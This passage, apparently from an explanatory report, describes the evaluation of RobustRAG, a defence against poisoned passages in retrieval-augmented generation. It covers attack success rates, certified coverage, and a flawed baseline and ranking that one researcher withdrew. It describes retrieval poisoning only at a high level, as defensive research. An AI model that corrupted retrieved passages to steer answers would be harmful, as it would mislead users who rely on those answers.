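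RobustRAG was evaluated with both known attacks and certificates. It reduced the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%, but the certificates cover only 38% of the news questions. Accuracy on the news questions under the worst possible attack is therefore at least 38%, but may be well below the accuracy under the tested attacks. Xiang and colleagues warn that testing with a weak attack makes a system look more robust than it is.

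A test can also be weaker than its designers intended. Fasolino found that a supposedly clean baseline in an earlier version of the experiment contained a corrupted passage. In addition, one method, which corrupts passages by changing their numbers, corrupted three passages in only 6% of the cases where it was supposed to. Fasolino withdrew the published ranking of corruption methods.
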